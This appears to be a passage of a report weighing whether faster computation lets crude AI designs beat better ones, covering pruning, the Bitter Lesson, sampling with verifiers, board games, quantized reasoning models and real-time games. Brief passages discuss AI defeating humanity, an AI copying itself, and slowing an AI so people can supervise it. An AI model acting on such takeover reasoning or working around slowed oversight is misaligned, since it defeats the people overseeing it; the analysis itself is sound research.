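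Learning from little data is different from learning with little computation. BabyLM, a contest to train language models on a child-scale amount of text, limits entrants to 10 or 100 million words and ten passes through them. As *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, it does not limit computation. A winning design could therefore use computation very inefficiently.

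Architecture is also only one possible cause of the gap. *Baby Scale* (2026) names two others, how models train and what kind of data they receive. A child often hears the word "cup" while holding one, but most language models have only the text. For this reason, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that comparing word counts may mislead. It estimates that an average college-age person has experienced about 350 million words. *Brain Efficiency* allows an older person 10 billion, but this assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. At a rate of 350 million words every 20 years, a person would reach only about 1.1 billion in that time.

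Cannell thought machines had caught up with humans at learning board games. He estimated in the essay that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, reached champion level after about 4 million positions, or 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years of training. But he got the 4 million by multiplying 100,000 updates by 4,000 positions each, which is actually 400 million. At his rate of about 100 positions per game, AlphaZero would have needed 4 million games, a hundred times as many as the professional.

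AlphaZero made poor use of its experience, but it still learned in about 30 hours what takes a person about ten years of practice, which is nearly 3,000 times as fast. A machine that learned as much from each step as a brain does, and took its steps a million times as fast, would get through those ten years in about five minutes, so AlphaZero took some 350 times as long as such a machine would. It overtook people by getting more experience than they do, but it had many processors and a game it could play against itself without waiting for anyone.

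### Designs that suit the chips

Even if the brain's architecture is better, copying it onto silicon could produce a worse machine. In *The hardware is the software*, Lavdevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) argue that the brain's physical materials shaped how it works. In the human cortex, for example, communication uses about 35 times as much energy as computation. Engineers who make electronic components imitate idealised neurons often need complicated circuits, which make the machine less efficient. Lavdevant and colleagues recommend borrowing only principles that work in any material, such as connecting vast numbers of simple units.

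Sara Hooker's essay "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) introduced that term for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that does not suit them can look like a failure for years. Deep neural networks benefited from such a match because GPUs are very good at the matrix multiplications they require, and the image-recognition network AlexNet took advantage of this in 2012. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, could now benefit in the same way. As manufacturers tailor chips to it, researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which repeatedly refines a whole passage and might turn out better in the long run.

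Sparse connections illustrate this. The brain has about 80 billion neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, so an average neuron has a little over a thousand connections out of 80 billion possible ones, in no regular pattern. Engineers can make an artificial network sparser by pruning, or deleting, its least important connections. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this by measuring perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. With the better of two pruning methods, deleting the least important half of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's connections, wherever they were in the network, raised its perplexity from 5.47 to 6.88.

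The pruned model needs half as many multiplications, but on GPUs every earlier program for multiplying pruned matrices was slower than ordinary multiplication of the full ones. The chip has to record where the surviving connections are, and this record can take up as much space as the connections themselves. The chip's fastest circuits also accept only one pattern of pruning, in which two of every four neighbouring connections survive. Pruning the same model to fit that pattern raised its perplexity to 11.3, so engineers had to choose between the better pruned model and the one the chip runs quickly.

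Lu and colleagues then wrote a program that moves most of the irregular connections into the regular pattern and handles the rest separately. It was the first to beat ordinary multiplication at this level of sparsity on H100-class chips. The hardware had not changed, so the earlier failures were partly due to software. A design may look worse than it is because nobody has yet written a good program for it.

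Counting operations can therefore give the wrong ranking. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) timed convolutional layers, which scan an image with a small grid of numbers called a kernel, on a fast GPU. They varied the shape of the layers but kept the number of operations constant. Larger kernels on smaller images took longer because the GPU could do less of the work in parallel. For some kernel sizes, a layer with 2.25 times as many operations as another even finished sooner. In a related test, layers ran 17 to 20% faster when the number of output channels (the separate maps a layer produces) was a multiple of four.

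The operation count is still useful for rough comparisons. *CARB* (2026) found a correlation of 0.89 between operations and running time in convolutional networks, so the count explains about 79% of the variation. In the experiments for *Bolmo*, which compared candidate components for a language model, it explained only 63 to 66%. The count can separate a huge network from a tiny one, but it may not show which of two similar designs is faster.

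A design that looks inefficient may therefore be the best one for existing chips. Before the program by Lu and colleagues, an unpruned network wasted many of its multiplications on connections that contributed little, but it still ran faster on a GPU than a pruned one. Whether it counts as crude depends on whether designs are compared per operation or per second on a particular chip. The ranking may also change when the chips or their software change.

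### Simple methods and more computation

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation have won by a large margin over methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying, but the gains then level off. General methods keep improving because the falling price of computation lets them use more of it.

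Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, then replaced them with networks that learn what to look for. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only the methods for discovering things, above all search and learning, and leave the discoveries to the machine.

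Later work has given the lesson some support. *Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article, cites a review of 20 years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference that found strong adherence to the lesson's principles. It also cites a study of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The study found that general techniques for stabilising a network's training did significantly better than improvements specific to reinforcement learning. This result favours general methods over specialised ones, but it does not show that computation can replace good design, because somebody had to invent the general techniques.

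Some hand-designed parts have also lasted. Sutton accepts that vision networks kept convolution, which builds in the assumption that a useful pattern may appear anywhere in an image. According to Minixhofer and colleagues, all the leading language models at the end of 2025 still split text into tokens from a fixed list, although models that read bytes can learn where to divide it. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that computation plus general methods "keeps winning" but asks within what range of problems this holds. Sutton's examples are games with clear rules and recognition tasks with plenty of training data, and neither closely resembles a struggle for power.

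The lesson also supports premise 2 less than it first appears to. Sutton's winning methods are simple but not crude in this report's sense, because they use large amounts of computation better than their rivals do. A method whose gains level off early is the worse design for anyone with many chips. Sutton also compares methods over decades in which computation became vastly cheaper. Two AI systems competing in the same year with equal hardware would not benefit from such a fall in price, and the one with more useful knowledge built in could win before its gains levelled off.

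## When more computation makes up for a poor design

A faster machine can act sooner, which matters in contests with a time limit, or think more about each decision. Premise 2, that speed can make up for poor design, depends mainly on how much the extra thinking improves decisions.

### How the extra work grows

Suppose a crude design runs on a machine a million times faster than its better-designed rival's. If the crude design needs 1,000 times as many steps on problems of every size, it still finishes 1,000 times sooner.

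Many design flaws get worse as problems grow. A crude program that finds duplicates in a list of *n* names by comparing every name with every other takes about *n*² steps. A better program reads the list once, keeping an index of the names so far, and takes about *n* steps. With its million-fold advantage in computing speed, the crude program is faster on any list shorter than a million names. The two take equally long at a million names, and at a billion the crude one takes 1,000 times as long.

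Trying every combination is much worse. A company choosing which of *n* projects to fund, when some projects depend on others, has 2<sup>n</sup> possible combinations. A standard method that treats the choice as a flow through a network needs about *n*³ steps. The crude program is still faster at *n* = 35. At *n* = 36 it falls behind, because it has to examine about 69 billion combinations while the standard method takes about 47,000 steps. Making the crude program another thousand times faster would only delay this until *n* = 47.

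Games are similar. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* moves ahead (counting each player's turn as one move) means examining 35<sup>d</sup> lines of play. Since 35<sup>4</sup> is about 1.5 million, a machine that is a million times as fast can look slightly less than four moves further ahead in the same time. Programmers gained more by changing the method. Alpha-beta pruning abandons a line as soon as it is clear that one of the players would avoid it, and still finds a move as good as the full search would. In the best case, it looks about twice as far ahead for the same work. When looking nine or more moves ahead, a machine that pruned this well would finish before a machine that was a million times as fast but searched every line.

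A million is also a generous figure. When steps must be done in order, a large language model on the fastest hardware is only about 400 times as fast as a person typing. The table shows what the same four designs could do with that smaller advantage.

| Crude design and its rival | Crude design a million times as fast | Crude design 400 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000*n* steps against *n* | Wins by a factor of 1,000 | Loses by a factor of 2.5 |
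| *n*² steps against *n* | Ties at *n* = 1,000,000 | Ties at *n* = 400 |
| 2<sup>n</sup> steps against *n*³ | Loses from *n* = 36 | Loses from *n* = 23 |
| Full search with 35 moves per position | Gains 3.9 moves of depth | Gains 1.7 moves of depth |

### Whether hard problems limit AI

Some writers have used this kind of growth to argue that AI of any design will have limited power. The technologist Ramez Naam, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could then design a successor only 1.4 times as intelligent as those designers, or 70% as intelligent as itself. The essay answers that such an AI could instead copy itself, and the copy would be just as intelligent as the original.

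The essay's broader reply is that the theorems about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a famous hard problem, but researchers have solved it exactly for up to 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the essay quotes, adds that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem, because "they'd merely need to be smarter than us". It is also often possible to avoid the hard problem, just as a spy who can't break a code may be able to steal the key.

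This reply is convincing as a defence of AI in general, but it is much weaker as a defence of crude AI. Mathematicians handled 1.9 million cities by using clever methods of approximation. A program that checked every route, at a billion routes a second, would need almost two years for 20 cities. A program a million times as fast would need nearly ten years for 25 cities.

The essay also makes a point in favour of crude designs. Theories of difficulty describe what happens as problems grow without limit, but real problems have a limited size. Quicksort, a method for sorting lists, is slower than merge sort in the worst case but usually faster. A simple method can therefore beat a sophisticated one on every problem that comes up in practice.

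*10 quick takes about AGI*, an online post, also denies that complexity theory sets practical limits on AI. One objection to the post was that intelligence must eventually come down to trying possibilities, whose number explodes. The author conceded that some codes may stay unbreakable even for a superintelligence, but pointed out that people design engines and computer chips without trying more than a tiny fraction of the possible designs. This is a good example, and it shows the value of a better search method.

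### Steps that a faster chip doesn't shorten

The calculations so far assume that the machine speeds up every part of a task. Amdahl's law also applies when part of a task has to wait for something outside the computer, such as a delivery or a person's reply. If the waiting took a tenth of the original time, the task can never become more than ten times as fast. Speeding up the other nine-tenths by a million gives:

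1/(0.1 + 0.9/1,000,000) = 9.9999

Waiting also makes poor design matter less. A program that needed 1,000 times as many steps for the same task would still be 9.9 times as fast as the original, because it too would spend nearly all its time waiting. A better design could pull clearly ahead only by waiting less, for example by learning as much from one experiment as the crude design does from five.

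Splitting computation among many minds also wastes some of it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team open to anyone. More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move and several strong young players coordinating them. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's rough count, the voters had ten thousand times as many synapses as Kasparov. They had to explain their ideas to one another in words, whereas copies of an AI might share a whole analysis at once. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, which weakens the evidence.

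### Repeated attempts and how to check them

A design that usually fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>, and the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>

A solver with a 1% chance of success on each attempt (*p* = 0.01) needs 69 attempts to reach a 50% chance of succeeding at least once and 459 to reach 99%. A million attempts give a 63% chance if *p* is one in a million, but only 1% if it is one in a hundred million. If *p* is zero, the solver never succeeds. A language model that chooses its words with some randomness can in principle write almost any text, so its *p* is rarely zero, but it can be too small for success to be likely in any practical number of attempts.

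*p* also varies from problem to problem, which makes repetition less useful than it would be if every problem had the average *p*. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave programming-contest problems to Gemma 2B, a small Google model. It solved 0.02% of them on the first attempt and 7.1%, more than 300 times as many, within 10,000 attempts. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, by the formula it would have solved about 86%. Its chance of success on most of the problems must therefore have been far below the average.

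A pile of 10,000 answers is useful only if something picks out the right one. A verifier is a procedure that does this, such as the tests that a contest runs on each program. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also lets through a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and the machine submits the first answer that passes. The probability that this answer is right is:

*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

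With *p* = 0.01 and a verifier that passes one wrong answer in ten, the submitted answer is right only 9% of the time. A solver with *p* = 0.5 and the same verifier would be right 91% of the time. These percentages don't depend on the number of attempts, so a faster machine submits an answer sooner but is no more likely to be right. Extra speed can help if it is used to run more checks. Two independent checks that each pass one wrong answer in ten would together pass one in a hundred, and the weaker solver would then be right about half the time. There would be no such gain if both checks passed the same wrong answers.

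In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programs that pass an incomplete set of tests but are still wrong. Weak models produced more of these false successes than strong ones. With imperfect tests, no number of attempts let a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When a wrong program did some harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

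Voting can replace a verifier when the right answer is the most common one. On a yes-or-no question, a solver that is right 60% of the time will be right about 98% of the time if it takes the majority of 101 independent attempts. The same method reduces a solver's accuracy from 40% to about 2%, so more computation makes the worse design wrong more often.

### The chimpanzee objection

People sometimes say that a chimpanzee with a million years to think would still not discover the theory of relativity. On this view, *p* is zero for some minds and some problems, so more time does not help. Yudkowsky has an imagined critic say that even chimpanzees able to pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably never understand linear algebra. In the 1997 exchange about Bostrom's genius dogs, Hal Finney argued that an average person would not arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics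 however long they thought. Finney proposed to test this by giving an average person unlimited time to solve hard puzzles from Mensa, the society for people with high IQs.

The best reason to accept the objection is that some minds lack the concepts a problem requires. Yudkowsky's example is that a chimpanzee can't represent the number thirty-seven. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and evolution can change the size of an organ fairly quickly. He infers that most of the difference between the species lies in how the brains work. This is evidence that architecture matters, although it comes from a single case.

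The comparison between chimpanzees and Einstein involves more than brain design, because people also have language and a huge population with which to accumulate knowledge. Einstein started from centuries of physics and mathematics that other people had written down. A person who grew up alone might not discover relativity in a million years either. Yudkowsky considers this explanation of human success at length, but the imagined critic could fairly reply that chimpanzees lack writing and science partly because of their brains.

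Natural selection is a stronger counterexample. It has no concepts, yet by making random changes and keeping those that helped animals reproduce, it eventually produced brains that could discover relativity. *10 quick takes about AGI* treats this as an upper limit on how hard it can be to find a method of general reasoning. A commenter replied that evolution had the equivalent of a vast amount of computation, spread across a whole planet.

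Evolution also did not have to find a whole mind at once, since each small improvement brought its own reward. Without such partial rewards, even a very simple target would take too long to find. Bostrom guessed that a program for general intelligence might be short enough for a person to memorise. Even if its length were an absurdly short 100 binary digits, there would be about 10<sup>30</sup> possible programs, and a machine that tested a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years to test them all.

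The chimpanzee objection therefore holds for a mind that can't change and lacks a necessary concept, but it is much weaker against a system that can learn and measure its progress along the way. Vinge allowed for this when he said the result might be different for the speeded-up dog if someone cleverly rewired its mind first.

### Chess and other board games

The rules of a board game are an almost perfect verifier, so board games are a favourable test for premise 2. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002), written by the machine's builders, describes a chess computer that could examine up to 200 million positions a second. At that speed it could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, too few to search every line seven moves ahead. Pruning let it look about twelve moves ahead on average, and it followed some lines much further. It also judged positions by about 8,000 features,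 many of which its designers had set by hand. It beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997. Its speed was essential, but its design was also far from crude.

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) matched AlphaZero against Stockfish, then the leading chess program. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000, but AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It still beat Stockfish when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

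However, AlphaZero had four of Google's AI chips in addition to the 44 processor cores that each program had, and its neural network did far more arithmetic for each position. The match shows that judging each position well can be worth more than looking at a thousand times as many, but not that AlphaZero used less computation. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to their program, and it became much stronger even though it examined fewer positions a second.

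Old chess programs did benefit from new hardware. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. In 1997 the best programs on ordinary computers were rated 2,400 to 2,500, against about 2,800 for Kasparov. By a common rule of thumb, doubling the speed of such a program added 50 to 70 points, which implies that a computer 20 to 250 times as fast would have closed the gap. Later desktop machines were that much faster. Giving the old computers more time per move might not have worked as well, because many had only about 16 megabytes of memory for storing their analysis. If both sides had received more time, strong human players would probably have gained more than the programs, because they were better at choosing which lines to examine.

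Running a new program on an old computer isolates the effect of design. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated that a modern version of Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. Hippke estimated that better methods were equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computation. Programs based on neural networks performed less well on slow machines, so some better designs need sufficiently fast hardware to outperform worse ones.

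The most systematic measurements come from Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and played saved copies against each other, with 1,024 games per pair. In the range where training was improving play, ten times as much computation added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games.

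In a very simple contest, each player draws one random number for each unit of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time, which matches the result in Hex. A player with a million times as many draws would lose about once in a million games. Jones thinks the match with Hex may be a coincidence, but it fits premise 2 well, because blind trying plus a perfect judge would then be enough.

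Other results from the same experiments show limits to what extra computation can achieve. The computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If the trend continued, a million times as much computation would extend perfect play from a 9 × 9 board only to about 16 × 16. On every board, the program played no better than at random until it had received a minimum amount of training.

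Jones also measured how far searching ahead during the game could replace training. A program with a tenth of the training needed about 15 times as much search to play equally well. At that rate, one with a thousandth of the training would need over 3,000 times as much search, but each program's gains from search levelled off within the range Jones tested, which ended at 512 positions per move. Jones suggests that search can replace training this well because it has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the program for all of them.

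The rate of return is not the same in every game. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) repeated the exercise with Connect Four and Pentago. The two games had similar rates, but the rate for Hex in Jones's data was different. According to the study, either the games or the networks could explain the difference, because Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider while the later experiments kept the depth fixed. All these programs also used essentially the same learning method, so the results show how much extra computation helps one good design but do not compare that design with a crude one.

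### Language models that think longer

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, for example by reasoning longer or trying many answers. It gives a small model a way to use extra speed. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model that had extra test-time compute with a model about 14 times as large, at equal total computation. The small model did better on mathematics problems it could already solve some of the time. The larger model did better on the hardest problems, where extra attempts helped the small one very little.

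*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with enough search, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A 3-billion-parameter model also beat the largest one on a harder competition. But a separate model scored the small models' reasoning step by step, and most of the scoring models had at least 7 billion parameters. The whole system was therefore less crude than the size of its solver suggests, and mathematics is a subject in which developers can train good scorers.

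A faster model can also lose because it thinks for longer. A developer can speed up a model by storing each parameter in 2 bits instead of the usual 16, which leaves less data to read from memory. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) tried this on two models from the Chinese Qwen3 family, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. When serving one request at a time, the 2-bit versions produced tokens 1.6 and 3 times as fast. The researchers then tested the models on nine sets of questions and grouped the results by how well the models could still reason.

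| Behaviour of the 2-bit version | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, 2-bit | Tokens per answer, 16-bit | Tokens per answer, 2-bit | Overall speed of 2-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | 95% | 94% | 861 | 1,027 | 2.6 times as fast |
| More mistakes, normal reasoning | 87% | 80% | 396 | 738 | 1.6 times as fast |
| Unstable reasoning | 86% | 63% | 1,792 | 12,222 | 0.23 times as fast |
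| Collapse | 74% | 17% | 9,111 | 24,978 | 0.44 times as fast |

Where reasoning became unstable, the "faster" version took more than four times as long to finish and was wrong more often. Sometimes its reasoning looped without reaching an answer. At other times it found an answer, often the right one, but kept checking and restating it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, raising the token limit from 4,000 to 32,000 made the full-precision 32-billion-parameter model more accurate, while the 2-bit version wrote much more and scored about the same.

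The 8-billion-parameter model at full precision wrote 79 tokens a second, nearly the same speed as the 2-bit version of the larger model, which wrote about 70.

| Test | 8 billion parameters, 16-bit | 32 billion parameters, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-Easy) | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.1% | 93.3% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 92.4% | 65.0% |
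| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 59.1% | 42.9% |

The choice of model made no difference on easy questions. The damage appeared on problems that need long chains of reasoning, where small errors can build up. These figures do not show that every shortcut fails this way, because they come from one model family and one compression method, and storing parameters in 4 bits usually does little harm.

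Alimaskina and colleagues recovered much of the loss by detecting repetition. Their program stopped a 2-bit model when it repeated the same 20-token sequence four times within about a thousand tokens. If the model had already given an answer, the program accepted it. Otherwise, the program started again with the full-precision version. This raised the smaller model's score on MATH-500 from 17% to 74%. Across the tasks with unstable reasoning, the combined system was 2.2 times as fast as full precision alone. On the tasks where reasoning had collapsed, it fell back on full precision so often that the speed advantage shrank to 9%.

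## When acting sooner beats deciding better

When a situation changes quickly or a rival is about to act, even a good decision may come too late to be of any use.

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cube from a conveyor belt that moves at 6.25 centimetres a second. If the robot takes 0.16 seconds to plan its movement, the cube moves a centimetre before the arm starts. A faster computer would shorten the delay. A gripper that opens a centimetre wider would catch the cube anyway, and a cleverer program would aim a centimetre ahead of the cube.

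Control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other changing systems, treats acting sooner and deciding better as a trade-off. According to *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on how quickly language models could run, the speed of control, its accuracy or power, and the intelligence of the controller can each substitute for the others. One example is a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by using a high-speed camera to see which shape the opponent's hand is forming, then quickly making the shape that beats it. The robot could beat even a genius every time with almost no intelligence.

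The robot's advantage depends on the rules. If both players had to write down their choices before showing them, its speed would be useless. According to the essay, giving up intelligence for speed can also hurt performance at the extremes, since a somewhat smarter controller can make up for a lot of lost speed.

### How often the right answer changes

How much a delay matters depends on how long a decision stays correct. In *StreamDecisionBench* (2026), Lin and Wang study programs that apply each decision until the next one arrives. Call-centre software, for instance, has to stop recording while a customer reads out a card number. If the command to stop comes three seconds late, the software records some of the digits.

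Suppose the right decision changes every *T* seconds, and a system needs *L* seconds to respond and judges correctly a fraction *U* of the time. If *L* is shorter than *T*, the decision in use is right for about this share of the time:

*U*(1 − *L*/*T*)

A slow system might take 5 seconds to make each decision and always get it right, while a fast one takes a quarter of a second but gets only 60% of its decisions right. They do equally well when the right decision changes about every 12 seconds. If it changes every 8 seconds, the fast system is acting on the right decision 58% of the time and the slow one 38%. If it changes once a minute, the slow system is acting on the right decision 92% of the time and the fast one 60%.

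Lin and Wang tested real models on simulated events from software debugging, an assembly station, support calls and a presenter's voice commands, with new information arriving every half second to eight seconds. When delay was ignored, OpenAI's Astra chose correctly 99.9% of the time, and Jev, a commercial model that only picks from a list of options, did so 62.4% of the time. When delay was counted, Astra's accuracy fell to 49.5%, while Jev, which answered in 0.23 seconds, was still right 58.5% of the time.

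Making models answer without reasoning first raised the score of one OpenAI model, Terra, from 52.1% to 55.5%, but lowered that of another, Luna, from 45.5% to 30.9%. Terra still judged fairly well without reasoning, while Luna's accuracy, not counting delay, fell from 89.9% to 43.5%.

### A fighting game and a simulated stock exchange

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on two tasks in which delay matters. Compressing a model from 16 bits per number to 8 did little harm, but 4 bits could ruin it, so Kang and colleagues wrote a program that compresses to 4 bits only the layers that tolerate it best.

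The first task was the video game *Street Fighter*, in which two characters fight each other. Higher scores in the table mean better results against the other models.

| Parameters | Average bits per number | Response time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8 | 195 ms | 5.99 |
| 7 billion | 7.2 | 354 ms | 2.33 |
| 3 billion | 8 | 222 ms | 2.19 |
| 3 billion | 16 | 349 ms | 0.25 |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −0.44 |
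| 1.5 billion | 8 | 142 ms | −1.25 |
| 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | −3.14 |
| 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | −5.94 |

The compressed 3-billion-parameter model beat both larger and smaller ones. The smallest model was the fastest but chose its moves badly. A character can perform only about five actions a second, so a model gains nothing from responding in less than 200 milliseconds. When two models were about equally fast, at 349 and 354 milliseconds, the larger one scored higher.

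Kang and colleagues call the scores Elo ratings, but they can't be on the usual scale. On that scale, the gap between the compressed 3-billion-parameter model and its 16-bit version would mean the compressed model won about 51% of their matches, but it won 80%. The scores are therefore useful mainly for ranking. An appendix gives slightly different scores, including −2.66 for the smallest model, but the same winner. The researchers also gave the smaller models extra examples of good play, which may have helped them against the larger ones.

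The clearest evidence that acting sooner helps comes from matches between versions of one model. The 8-bit version of the 3-billion-parameter model plays almost the same moves as the 16-bit version but responds in 36% less time, and it won 29 of 40 matches. Converting 30% of the layers to 4 bits raised the number of wins to 32, a difference that could easily be luck. Converting 60% made the model even faster, but it won only 5 matches.

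The second task was trading on a simulated exchange that used Nvidia and Amazon share prices from 5 August 2024. Each model started with $10,000. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeded 2%, the models decided whether to trade, and faster models received better prices.

| Parameters | Average bits per number | Response time | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 ms | 26.52% |
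| 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | 23.14% |
| 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | 17.20% |
| 14 billion | 6.4 | 623 ms | 12.93% |
| 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | −3.28% |
| 7 billion | 7.6 | 386 ms | −7.25% |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −12.94% |

The 14-billion-parameter model gained from moderate compression, but every version of the 7-billion-parameter model lost money, and the slowest version lost the least. Kang and colleagues explain that responding faster does not help a model that trades badly and may make it lose money faster. With almost the same response time, about 620 milliseconds, the heavily compressed larger model made 12.93% while the smaller one lost 3.28%.

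The 26.52% that the abstract presents as an improvement is the total return. The gain over the same model at 8 bits was 3.38 percentage points, which is weak evidence from a test of two shares over one day of prices. The gap between the larger and smaller models is more convincing.

### StarCraft with a slowed player

A small experiment in 2024 slowed down a model without otherwise changing it. The experimenter wanted to know whether people could supervise a strong AI by running it slowly, and used *StarCraft II*, a game in which players build bases and armies in real time. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old, received text descriptions of the game and replied with a list of orders.

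GPT-3.5 won about half its matches against the game's fifth-level computer opponent when the game paused for its replies, but none when the game ran in real time. The experimenter therefore matched it against the easiest opponent, which followed a simple set of rules, and added delays to its average response time of 6.15 seconds.

| Added delay | 0% | 100% | 200% | 300% | 400% | 500% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
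| Response time | 6.2 s | 12.3 s | 18.5 s | 24.6 s | 30.8 s | 36.9 s |
| Games won out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Ten games per setting are enough to distinguish the two ends of the table, but too few to show where the decline begins. Seven wins out of ten at a given setting are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, and two wins with a rate from 3% to 56%.

The record of one game suggests that GPT-3.5 had poor judgement as well as slow execution, although the experimenter thought it kept making good decisions and blamed only its slowness. Almost fourteen minutes in, it had 12,120 unspent minerals and an army made up entirely of workers, and it described this as the early stage of the game.

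A critic objected that nobody had trained the model to play slowly. A good slow player would build defences that fire without orders and focus on long-term strategy, so the test probably exaggerates how much a delay hurts a capable player. The experimenter replied that a future model might work out for itself that it was too slow and change its strategy.

Later work supports the objection. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) argues that current agents do poorly in real-time games because they were trained in environments that wait for them to act. It proposes training them against a clock that starts slowly and gradually speeds up.

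Newer models also do badly when the game does not pause while they respond. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), Pan, Li and colleagues tested models on six kinds of game, including *Snake* and *Tetris*. GPT-6.1-sol, which took 19 seconds per reply, beat Jev in five of them when the game paused. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

Pan and colleagues also tested nine other models of Jev's kind, all of which answered in under a second. The two highest scorers, with 16.62 and 16.34 points, were among the slowest. Both had 27 billion parameters, while the fastest had 4 billion and scored 7.42. Once a model was quick enough to play at all, better judgement mattered more than answering a few tenths of a second sooner.

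### Robots that think less and take longer

On a task that waits, a robot can lose the time it saves by thinking faster, much as the 2-bit language models did. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Speedup Paradox*, studied robots that plan a short series of movements, carry it out and then look again. If thinking takes *t* seconds, the movements take *m* seconds and the robot repeats this *N* times, the whole task takes:

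*N*(*t* + *m*)

Suppose a robot spends 0.2 seconds thinking and 0.8 seconds moving in each round. Halving the thinking time reduces each round from 1 second to 0.9. If the rougher plans make the robot miss more often and need 12% more rounds, the task takes slightly longer than before.

Wang and colleagues tested a real robot arm that had to put a cube in a box. Its program starts with random movements and refines them in steps, so using fewer steps takes less computation but produces rougher movements. On a fast graphics card, the arm took about 20% longer to finish the task with one step than with ten. This comparison used only five trials per setting and counted only the successful ones.

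They then had a robot arm grasp a cube on a moving conveyor. The arm received two points for a firm grasp and one for touching the cube with only one finger, so it could score up to 60 in 30 trials. They added delays to imitate a slower computer.

| Refinement steps | Score with the fast computer | Score with the slow computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 48 | 45 |
| 16 | 50 | 26 |

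On the slow computer, the rougher four-step program did much better than the careful one because it reacted sooner. The careful program was quick enough on the fast computer and did slightly better than the rougher one. This weakens premise 2, because hardware that lets a crude design respond in time may do the same for a better one.

### What being first is worth in real markets

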